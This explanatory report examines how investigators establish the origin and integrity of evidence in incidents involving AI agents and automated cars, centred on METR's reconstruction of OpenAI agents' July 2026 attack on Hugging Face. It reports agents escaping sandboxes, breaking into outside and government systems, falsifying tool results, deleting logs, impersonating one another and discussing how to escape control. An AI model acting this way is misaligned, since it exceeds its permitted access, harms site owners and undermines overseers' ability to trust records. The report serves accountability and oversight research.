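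The witness receives hashes rather than conversations, which limits the privacy risk. A hash of something guessable, such as a phone number, can still reveal it, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding random data before hashing prevents this. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can disclose three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

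A person may have a legal right to have their data erased, which appears to conflict with keeping a log that cannot be altered. The usual solution is to encrypt the content, store it apart from the chain of hashes, and destroy the key when the data must be erased. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, the operator clears the encrypted content of old entries and records the erasure as a new entry in the chain. An investigator can still verify that the agent made a particular decision on a particular day, but not what the erased content contained. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that the operator must also destroy the master material for that batch, because anyone who has it can regenerate the individual keys. They do not claim that this satisfies the EU's data protection law. A developer could also use this method to erase evidence while claiming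 to protect privacy. The witness could prove that the developer had erased something, but nobody could recover it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their log, partly because it may contain trade secrets and partly because some providers forbid customers to record it. This would be a poor choice for incident investigations, since METR relied on the agents' reasoning for its findings about their motives. A developer could commit a hash of the reasoning and withhold the text until an investigator needed it.

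### Who uses such logs

Certificate Transparency shows that the method can work at large scale. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same design to AI agents' actions, reports that Certificate Transparency protects billions of certificates. The designers of Certificate Transparency intended browsers to enforce logging by refusing any certificate missing from the logs, but no comparable outside party enforces logging for AI agents.

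Most of the published work for AI systems consists of prototypes. Dai and colleagues examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had their own append-only log, and one of those added a checksum. Kuan told Help Net Security that the people using halo-record are "mostly engineers and security researchers kicking the tires", although insurers have begun to ask about tamper-evident logs.

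The largest industry effort is a specification called TRACE, which the Linux Foundation adopted in August 2026 with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), it uses processors' built-in security features to produce a signed record of which software an agent ran and which policies applied. This partly addresses the problem of unrecorded events, because an outsider can confirm that an unmodified logging program was running. However, the outsider then has to trust the chip maker, and an agent that bypasses the program still leaves no entry. Developers downloaded TRACE's reference software nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, but downloads don't show how many companies use it on live systems.

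The law does not yet require any of this. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), whose author is developing a log-signing tool, notes that Article 12 of the Act requires automatic logs but does not mention protection against tampering. Zhao notes that even this duty begins only in December 2027 for high-risk uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A draft internet standard for agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but only from those who choose to implement it.

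## Can outsiders establish where a digital record came from?

In July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI had fingerprints of its logs, so METR had to work out where the records came from by comparing them with one another. The team wanted to know which agent had written each message on the board, which agents had acted on it, and when.

### Matching messages to agents

Each message on the board was a folder name, so its author's transcript contains the command that created the folder, including the full message. An investigator can therefore search the transcripts for the text of any message on the board. METR also used this search to estimate how much activity was missing from its transcripts.

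When METR had only the first 285 or so transcripts, it was unsure whether a name such as JAN183411 always belonged to one agent. With about 1,300, it could trace almost any message to its author. Each name usually belonged to a single run, although agents sometimes misidentified one another.

Automatic messages are harder to trace. Some agents started scripts that kept posting on their own, and one script posted a message about three and a half hours after its agent's transcript ended. Resets of an agent's container, the isolated environment where its programs ran, also made tracing harder because they erased the recent part of both the transcript and the agent's memory. After one reset, an agent noted in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending. METR identified that agent as the author from the context, without finding the command that sent the messages.

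Showing that an agent read a message is also harder than showing that it wrote one. An agent that listed the board's contents received thousands of names at once and ignored most of them, so METR counted a message as read only if the agent did something in response. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts in sections and pick out the most important messages each agent had written and the most important ones it had read. It then paired the two lists.

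The resulting database contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, well above METR's estimate of the number on the board. METR thinks the model counted some messages twice and included many that agents had tried and failed to post, for instance because they were too long. This makes the database a poor basis for counting messages, though it is still useful for tracing who influenced whom.

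Both the board and the transcripts came from OpenAI, but separate systems recorded them. To plant a convincing false message, someone would have had to add it to the copy of the board, the supposed author's transcript, and the transcript of every agent that answered it. OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have invented the main events. Removing a short exchange between two agents would have been much easier.

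The matches also don't show which model an agent ran on. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the transcripts already sorted by model, and METR couldn't check the sorting because it had no access to the internal model.

### Estimating when agents acted

The transcripts listed each agent's actions in order, but gave only approximate times for the start and end of the run. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct when every action happened. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the time. Some agents had run a command that prints the time on the computer's clock, and others had received a web server reply that included the current date and time. Agents often learned the time only because they had reached the internet, which OpenAI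 had meant to prevent.

Between two clock readings, METR assumed that every message in the transcript, whether an action or a passage of reasoning, took equally long:

estimated time of message *k* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*k* − *n*₁) / (*n*₂ − *n*₁)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the positions of the two readings in the transcript, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the times they show. Suppose an agent reads the clock at message 200, when it is 14:00, and again at message 260, when it is 14:10. The formula spaces the messages ten seconds apart, which puts message 215 at 14:02:30. But if the command in message 210 took eight minutes to run and everything else went quickly, the true time of message 215 was about 14:08:30.

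METR extended the line before the first reading in a transcript or after the last only if at least four nearby readings fitted it well. Otherwise, it used the approximate start or end time of the run. It also adjusted the method for container resets, but OpenAI had the details redacted to protect its intellectual property.

To test the method, METR hid one known reading at a time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the real value. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds. Nine in ten estimates were within about a minute and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours.

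METR acknowledges that these results make the method look better than it is. Clock readings tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had close neighbours. Estimates may be wrong by hours in stretches with few readings, or near the beginning or end of a run. METR's reconstruction placed one event before the message board existed. METR thinks this is a mistake, and that either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or its classifier misread the event.

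For a second check, METR picked 20 actions and asked OpenAI for their true times. Ten were clock readings, which were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between readings, and their estimated times were accurate to within a few minutes. This is encouraging, but ten estimates is a small sample. If 10% of all the estimates were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would still include none of the bad ones about 35% of the time.

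METR chose the actions, so OpenAI could not offer only the easy ones. But OpenAI looked up the answers in records that METR could not open. If those records were wrong, or had been altered along with the transcripts, the comparison could still have shown a match. The check shows that METR's arithmetic agrees with OpenAI's logs, but METR had to trust OpenAI that the logs were accurate. Hugging Face could provide a more independent check. When a transcript shows an agent sending a request to Hugging Face, the receiving server should have recorded when it arrived.

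A timing error of a few minutes would hardly change an account of the attack's general course, but it could change which agents appear to have led and which to have followed, because hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face at around noon on 11 July.

### Possible changes to the board and the transcripts

OpenAI's copy of the board was made on 20 July, and its last entries are from 19 July. By then, according to OpenAI's Black Hat presentation, agents had gained administrator permissions on a cluster running Artifactory. METR thinks this probably made it fairly easy for the agents to edit or delete messages.

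METR searched its transcripts for agents trying to change the board and found several attempts, none of which appeared to succeed. It concludes that material changes were unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them, but says it cannot exclude them. The search is reassuring about the days of the attack but much less so about the following week, because METR had no transcripts of the agents that had broken into OpenAI's own systems by 19 July.

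Someone could look for deletions by checking the board for messages that appear in the transcripts. However, a message would also be missing if an agent had tried to post it and failed, so each missing message would need to be examined more closely.

The transcripts were better protected than the board. Many agents edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so this did not affect what METR read. METR found no case in which an agent changed earlier entries in the real transcript, though again it could not rule this out. Agents did falsify tool results in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), but METR describes these falsifications as small and obvious tests.

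METR's clock readings were tool results too, so an agent could in principle have falsified the time. METR discarded readings that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with the start and end of the run. This check would catch a crude forgery but might miss a change of a few minutes.

### What the agents' signatures prove

Anyone who could create a folder on Artifactory could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Within about half an hour, an agent calling itself CDA23 began signing its messages.

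CDA23 used Ed25519, a standard method for signing messages. A program generates two linked numbers, a private key that the agent keeps and a public key that it publishes. The agent computes a signature from the private key and the text of the message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with the matching private key and that the text has not changed since it was signed.

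By the end of the day, 19 agent identities had published keys and signed 429 messages. A valid signature shows an investigator that the text has not changed since someone signed it. If two messages have valid signatures under the same key, whoever signed each one held the same private key.

The signature does not show which run held the key. An agent could have given its private key to another agent, or another agent could have broken into its container and stolen it. The first claim to a name was also unverified. If an impostor had published a key as JANFE78 before the real JANFE78 did, all the impostor's later messages would have passed the check.

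An investigator needs the transcript in which an agent generated a key to connect that key with a run. CDA23 signed 90 messages, more than any other identity, but METR never located its run. The run was not in the first set of transcripts, and the team had no time to search the larger set. METR found transcripts of other agents checking CDA23's signatures. Agents' signatures also came too late to help with most of the attack, because agents signed nothing until two days after they had broken into Hugging Face.

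### Comparing the records with Hugging Face's

Hugging Face's technical timeline is the best published test of OpenAI's records because it draws on servers that OpenAI did not control. According to the passages quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The first action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the last action came after the security team had cut network access.

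The transcripts agree with Hugging Face's timeline that access ended on 13 July. They show the remaining agents finding that their Hugging Face credentials no longer worked, and one agent telling the board. METR knew the date from the timeline before it looked at the transcripts, but the agents' reactions were in records that Hugging Face had never held.

The two accounts also roughly agree on when the agents got in. Hugging Face says the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure, and counting back from their last action puts their entry in the early hours of 11 July. According to METR, an agent first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 UTC that day.

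The two accounts match less closely at the start. METR puts the agents' first interest in Hugging Face at about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, more than five hours after the first action Hugging Face lists. The gap is probably there because Hugging Face used sandbox logs, which may include what the agents did in the sandbox before they turned to Hugging Face. METR dates the takeover of the Modal sandbox to the same morning. Someone with both sets of logs could settle this by comparing the first few entries.

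Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, so the published timeline is not entirely independent of OpenAI. A future investigator would do better to ask Hugging Face for the server logs behind the timeline, which are independent.

### The German wiki

In other cases, outsiders found the evidence without the developer's help. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that AI agents had been using DSEWiki, a German programming wiki, as a message board. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents were apparently taking a test of web research and exchanged thousands of messages to help one another. The messages began in late May and continued for about six weeks.

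The researchers could read all the agents' posts that were still on the wiki. When a moderator started deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the messages carried 3,700 different names, all chosen by the agents. The number of names may differ from the number of agents, since one agent can use several names. Some posts also discussed how to impersonate the site's moderators.

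To show whose agents these were, the researchers relied on four kinds of clue, which TechSpot lists.

| Clue | What it supports | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from network addresses that OpenAI owns | Someone or something on OpenAI's network opened the wiki | Staff might have visited, and a visit is not an edit |
| Traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud | Consistent with OpenAI, which rents computers there | So do many other companies |
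| Page requests from ChatGPT | An OpenAI product opened the page | A member of the public may have asked it to |
| Names in a style typical of OpenAI | The agents may have known who ran them | Anyone can type a name |

The first clue is the strongest. Every computer on the internet has a numerical address, and public registers record which organisation controls each block of addresses. But to connect a particular message with OpenAI, an investigator needs the wiki's own record of the address it was saved from.

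An address also identifies only the last machine a request passed through. In July, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. Agents then sent requests through the Modal sandbox, and one looked for relays whose addresses would look like those of home internet connections. An investigator who relied only on addresses might have blamed Modal's customer or a household.

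The clues are more convincing together, because a prankster would have struggled to produce the visits from OpenAI's own network. Still, TechSpot noted that nobody had independently confirmed the attribution. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, OpenAI first disputed the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the report before publication. It later confirmed publicly that the agents were its own.

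The Reuters journalists Satter and Seetharaman reported on 9 September that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten further websites in this way, citing six sets of independent investigators and data that Reuters had reviewed. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) gave a more cautious account the next day, reporting that volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class, but that nobody had traced the activity on most of the new sites to any company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

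That caution was reasonable. METR notes that people have reported similar message boards by other companies' agents, so building one does not by itself identify the agents as OpenAI's. Smaller resemblances can also mislead. The messages on the Artifactory board began with "zz", much like the wiki's backup page. But METR believes the agents on Artifactory chose those letters because their listing tool showed names in reverse alphabetical order, whereas the agent on the wiki was trying to avoid a moderator. The two groups could therefore have chosen the same letters independently.

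### Government websites

Transluce found its evidence in public records of what agents had asked other websites to fetch. One source was urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address on a user's behalf and reports what it finds. An agent without free access to the internet could use it as a relay. The visit would reach the target website from urlquery, but urlquery kept a record of the address the agent had requested, often with details of its search.

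In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe three attempts by agents to break into public data sites while looking up ordinary facts. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. They found no sign that any attempt succeeded, but the public record is incomplete because some urlquery scans are private and the agents may have used other routes.

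Cable and colleagues attribute the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the same agents that used the German wiki, because of shared targets, tactics and timing. Shared targets are fairly weak evidence, because any company's agents would visit the same sites if they were taking the same test. The timing is more persuasive, because a larger set of similar requests on urlquery, which grew into the thousands from mid-April, collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. The simplest explanation is that one operator stopped or changed its runs.

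The evidence is weaker for earlier requests. On 6 March an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first asked for the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. Thousands of later requests used the same unusual technique, which makes a connection plausible. For bursts of requests in November 2025 about theme parks and Thai government data, Cable and colleagues have little more evidence than similar questions and some shared sources, and they say they are less confident that the same agents were responsible.

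#### The Education Department and the Canadian archive

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves a copy of any page a user requests. On 17 June, agents used the archive to send more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site with data on civil rights in schools. One request was a crude, unsuccessful attempt to get past the site's filters.

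The agents' requests specified the 2017–18 school year, bullying related to race, and four southern states. These details match a question in DeepSearchQA about which of those states had the most school counsellors per reported victim. DeepSearchQA is a set of research problems that Google has published and anyone can download, so the match identifies the test but not the company that was running it.

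More than 10,000 of the requests also contained a tag beginning with "oai", presumably short for OpenAI, and 99.6% of those used the search terms from that question. In the example Cable and colleagues give, the digits after "oai" can be read as seconds since the start of 1970, a common way for computers to store the time, which gives 08:03:28 UTC on 17 June, about 16 seconds before the time the archive recorded. A program therefore probably generated the tag as it made the request, perhaps to force the archive to fetch a fresh copy. Another company's agents would have had little obvious reason to label their requests this way, though they could have done so.

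The tag is good evidence of where a request came from, but only about one in twenty requests have it. The attempt to get past the filters came at 11:26, more than three hours after the tagged example, and its published address has no tag. Attributing the attempt to OpenAI requires assuming that the same group of agents sent both requests, which the similar search terms make likely.

Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute a similar case to OpenAI. On 28 May and 9 June, Arquivo.pt recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada about divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen contained attempted attacks. The tactics and dates resemble those of agents the researchers had linked to OpenAI, but both would also fit another company's agents with similar training.

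#### What OpenAI confirmed

On the day Transluce published its urlquery findings, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues say these intrusions probably include the incident they found. That is difficult to confirm because the case Australian officials described involved a different site. According to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, an agent reached public and non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service on 18 June, two days before the attempt on the health institute. OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, twelve weeks later.

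A few days after the Australian announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with American government sites in unexpected ways. Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive as describing an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents used the internet during training and testing. According to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*, agents had read public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had used developer credentials found online to get public data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it was still investigating the Education Department case.

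Outsiders sometimes need the developer's help to establish where a record came from, as in the Census Bureau case. A request made with someone else's valid credentials would normally look as if it came from the credentials' owner. An investigator relying on the bureau's logs might have suspected an innocent programmer, whereas OpenAI could see the agent using the credentials.

OpenAI could probably settle the Education Department case the way METR traced messages on the board. Each "oai" tag that includes the time to a fraction of a second is almost certainly unique. If OpenAI searched its transcripts for a few of these tags and found the matching commands, it could identify the runs and check whether the attempt to get past the filters also came from one of those runs. Finding nothing would be less informative, because OpenAI might no longer have the transcripts from June.

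## When the evidence is a physical device

When an AI system runs in a car, some of the evidence of an accident is stored on a device that the police can seize. An investigator who has the device does not depend on the maker for every record, unlike METR's team, which depended on OpenAI. But switching the device on can alter its memory, and often only the maker has the tools to read it. The maker may also have a copy of the data on its servers.

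### Seizing and copying a device

Whoever seizes a device has to decide first whether to switch it off. Switching it off erases its working memory, but a device that stays on may overwrite old files or receive a command to delete them. A bag lined with metal fabric can block a running device's radio signals. The investigator photographs the device and its connections, then puts it in a numbered evidence bag with a seal that tears visibly if someone opens it. Like a hash, the seal can reveal only tampering that happens after it is applied.

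Data is harder to copy from a device such as a car's computer than from the office computers that NIST's 2006 guide mainly covers. An analyst can remove an office computer's disk and read it through a write-blocker, but the storage in a car's computer is usually a chip soldered to the circuit board. Starting the computer to read the chip also starts its software, which may write new log entries, install an update or delete files to free space.

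It is safer to read the chip directly, either through contacts on the board or after removing it. This still carries some risk because many chips contain a small controller that clears space marked for deletion whenever it has power, and a write-blocker cannot stop it. Investigators should therefore make a complete copy the first time they read the chip.

The controller can also cause two readings of the same chip to give different hashes even if nobody tampered with it, so the parties need to agree on one image, hash it in everyone's presence and each take a copy. Even with a verified copy, the analysts may be unable to read the data because it is in the maker's proprietary format or encrypted with a key that only the maker has.

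### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been looking for a phone he had dropped. He said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla, claiming that Autopilot was defective and that the company had not adequately warned drivers.

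To find out what Autopilot had detected, they needed a file called the collision snapshot. After a crash, the car compiles this file from camera and sensor data, and Tesla can turn it into an "augmented" video that shows what the system detected and where it planned to steer. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded its snapshot automatically and Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. The data stayed on the chip, but the computer could overwrite it.

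| Date | The car's computers | Tesla's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2019 | Send the snapshot and mark the local copy for deletion | Receive the snapshot |
| June 2019 | A police officer takes them to a Tesla service centre, where a technician reports corrupted data | Tesla gives the officer one video and some other records, but no snapshot |
| 2019 to mid-2024 | Stay with the Florida Highway Patrol | Tesla searches after a request in May 2023 and says it never received a snapshot |
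| August 2024 | Pass to the plaintiffs | Tesla still says it has no snapshot |
| 30 October 2024 | Both sides inspect them, and the plaintiffs' experts recover the snapshot | Tesla later accepts that it had the snapshot from the start |

A highway patrol officer took two computers from a wrecked Tesla, one that ran the touchscreen and one that ran Autopilot. He could not read the Autopilot data, so a Tesla lawyer arranged for him to bring both computers to a service centre. Kushner (2026) reports in *Paint It Black* that the technician there normally dealt with damaged batteries and had no training in forensic data recovery. The technician later swore that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that account after finding that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

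Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, told Kushner that connecting the computers began to overwrite the data on them. The officer had let Tesla, the company with the most at stake, handle the originals before anyone had copied them. He had few alternatives, though, because Tesla stored the data in a format outsiders could not normally decode.

### How Tesla searched its servers

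*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out Tesla's explanation. When a snapshot arrives, Tesla's system lists it under an identifier for the car's Autopilot computer. The system then unpacks the snapshot and spreads the files across its servers under a second identifier, for the trip. Tesla searched under both identifiers, found no snapshot, and told the plaintiffs and the court that it had concluded the car never sent one.

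The same search did find video from the car's front camera and a diagnostic log. Those files should have made Tesla doubt its conclusion. According to Kushner, the manager of Tesla's Autopilot team testified that the company would have received either the whole data set or nothing. The video on Tesla's servers therefore suggested that the rest of the data had arrived too.

### What the car's computer showed

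When the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the highway patrol, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs were consulting a hacker known as greentheonly, who had been taking such computers apart for years. He told them that switching it on could easily destroy the evidence.

The two sides eventually agreed on a joint inspection at the highway patrol's evidence facility in Miami. Greentheonly read the Autopilot computer at chip level, bypassing Tesla's software, while Tesla's representatives watched. Jason Lewis, a consultant who had worked on cybersecurity for the Secret Service, checked each step. The extraction took five hours, and Lewis made four copies of the data, one for each party.

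Greentheonly opened one copy in a Starbucks near the airport. Within minutes he found the snapshot, still marked for deletion, and log entries recording that the car had sent it and Tesla had received it. Those entries mattered almost as much as the snapshot because they were evidence about Tesla's servers, and Tesla had not had possession of the log since the service centre visit. An investigator can use such entries for a tracing test by asking the maker to produce the file matching each confirmed upload in the device's log.

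Greentheonly did not testify. His anonymity mattered less than it might have, because Lewis had watched the copying and Tesla could repeat the analysis on an identical copy. Even so, in a November 2024 letter quoted by Kushner, Tesla's outside lawyer wrote that the transmitted data "does not include either the crash video or snapshot data".

### A mistake or a cover-up?

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately withholding the snapshot and trying to delete it. They asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case against the company without a trial. She refused in April 2025. She found too little evidence that Tesla had meant to withhold or destroy anything, but she called its failure to find the data negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data.

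Tesla's explanation is plausible. A search that relies on an index will miss a file whose index entry is wrong or gone, and the file will appear never to have existed. Tesla also offered to pay the plaintiffs' costs before Bloom ordered it to. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy", and told the jury that Tesla had no reason to hide data that showed the driver had time to react. But Bloom did not rule out bad faith. She wrote that the burden of proving it was "exceptionally high" for the penalty the plaintiffs wanted.

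It is still unclear what happened to the copy on the servers. The Autopilot manager testified that someone at Tesla had most plausibly deleted it, probably along with a large batch of other files. Bloom wrote in the order that Tesla had the snapshot on its servers all along. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) wrote that the plaintiffs' experts had confirmed that nobody deleted or corrupted the relevant data. These accounts could all be roughly right if somebody deleted the original package but not the unpacked files, though the order does not establish this.

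Investigators should be slow to infer deletion from a missing file. In a later lawsuit over another Autopilot crash, near Houston, the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that Tesla had probably deleted data. According to a correction to Kushner's article, they found during discovery that Tesla had not deleted it.

### The verdict and the appeal

The parties still disputed who was to blame after the snapshot was recovered. In the augmented video, Autopilot detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles an hour, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the system had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver. Tesla argued from the same video that the driver could have avoided the crash if he had been watching the road.

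On 1 August 2025 the jury found that the car was defective and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to the driver. Tesla owed about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury did not have to decide whether Tesla had hidden evidence. According to Tesla's motion, Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. Tesla says this prejudiced the jury. That may be true, because the motion quotes one of the plaintiffs' own experts as saying she thought the jury had punished a cover-up.

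In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla asked the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit to vacate the verdict, and the appeal was still pending on 9 November, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

### Cruise had the video

Investigators can also receive an incomplete account even when the company has found all its records. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The taxi's cameras recorded what happened, and Cruise had the video by the next morning.

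Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with officials. The firm's *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024) found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. At those meetings, Cruise staff played the video or tried to, but did not mention the dragging. They intended officials to learn about it from the video, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing that part. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

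Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. The report was harsh for one the company had paid for. The firm had read the staff's internal messages, which METR's team could not do at OpenAI.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It did so in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which federal prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company meets their conditions. Cruise had already agreed to pay the road safety regulator $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. Companies sometimes accept deferred prosecution agreements to avoid a trial, but an admission to prosecutors deserves more weight than a conclusion by the company's own law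 firm.

Showing a video at a meeting also leaves the viewer with no copy. Cruise and California's Department of Motor Vehicles later disagreed about whether the department's officials had seen the whole video on 3 October. The department says it received its own copy ten days later, after hearing about the dragging from another agency. If Cruise had handed over the file and its hash at the meeting, a bad connection would not have mattered, and nobody would have had to rely on memory.

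### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, a team checking an OpenAI conference room for surveillance equipment found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. No court has yet ruled on the charge. OpenAI had again examined the evidence before any outside investigator, although this case did not involve a failure by an AI system.

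OpenAI said it had used its models "to understand the device and where it had come from" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The wording of its statement suggests that it did at least some of this work before calling the FBI. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that the models helped investigators analyse copies of the device's stored data and track changes to it.

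Working on copies was the right method. But The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* describes the stored data as encrypted and inaccessible. Both reports could be accurate if only the recordings were encrypted and OpenAI analysed the device's software. OpenAI has not publicly said who made the first copy, whether the recorder was running at the time, or when the FBI received the original.

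A device can also carry fingerprints and DNA, which a copy of its memory does not preserve. Adam Pilton, a security adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, warned that OpenAI could have destroyed such traces by mishandling the recorder, though he did not claim to know that it had. Such traces could matter at a trial because the room had no security camera when someone installed the device. Prosecutors have other evidence, including office footage that allegedly shows the engineer near the room on nearly a dozen occasions.

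According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026), OpenAI's security staff found a second recorder in a bag that allegedly held the engineer's wallet and identification. His lawyers can therefore ask how the company handled both devices. OpenAI had good reason to act quickly, since the first recorder might have been transmitting and there might have been others. It could have dealt with the immediate danger by closing the room, photographing the device in place and calling the FBI before anyone unplugged it.

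### What it helps to hold the device

The Florida Highway Patrol held the Tesla's computers for five years without learning what was on them. Its custody still proved decisive, because the plaintiffs could examine the originals after Tesla's search had failed. The same approach may not work for newer cars. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a crash today.

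American rules deal with a simpler version of this problem. Many cars have an event data recorder, which stores readings such as speed and braking around the time of a crash, and the manufacturer must ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available. If that duty also covered data from driver-assistance systems, police could copy the data on a car's computer without first taking the computer to the manufacturer. The manufacturer could still protect the owner's privacy by requiring a warrant before it released the decryption key.

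Even a readable device contains only what its maker designed it to record. The Tesla's snapshot showed that Autopilot had detected an obstacle. To learn why the software gave no earlier warning, an investigator would also need the source code, the design documents and the company's test results, none of which are in the car.

Having the device would help even less with an agent that runs in a data centre, because developers usually withhold the model's weights from investigators and one run can use many machines. If police had seized a server from OpenAI in July, they would have had an original that OpenAI could no longer change, but they would still have needed OpenAI's engineers to tell them which other machines to take.

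## What redactions and sealed material prevent outsiders from verifying

METR's team read about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack but could publish only what OpenAI allowed. Readers of its August report therefore have to rely on METR's account of much of the evidence, and METR itself had to rely on OpenAI's account on some points. By contrast, the plaintiffs who recovered the Tesla's crash data could show it to a jury.

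How much anyone can check depends on who saw the original material.

| Who saw the material | Example from July 2026 | What METR could check | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, but not the public | More than 70 passages of agents' raw reasoning in METR's private report to OpenAI | The exact words and their place in the transcript | Whether METR's account is consistent with itself and with Hugging Face's |
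| METR received only a description | The results of OpenAI's own search for severe deception | Whether its own searches of the transcripts gave a similar result | That METR reports receiving this description |
| Nobody outside OpenAI and its advisers, as far as is publicly known | Transcripts of the agents that took over OpenAI's research machines on 19 July | Nothing | Nothing, unless another company kept records |

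OpenAI researchers told METR that they were scanning the transcripts for severe deception and had found nothing notable so far. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, but OpenAI attested that the team was missing no critical steps from the ten days or so before that date. METR's report attributes both statements to OpenAI, and repeating them as METR's conclusions would overstate how well they are supported.

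### What OpenAI removed from the August report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could describe the general scope and terms of its work. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, even if it was neither a trade secret nor a security risk. According to METR's timeline, OpenAI sent redactions on 12, 20 and 24 August, the last of them two days before publication.

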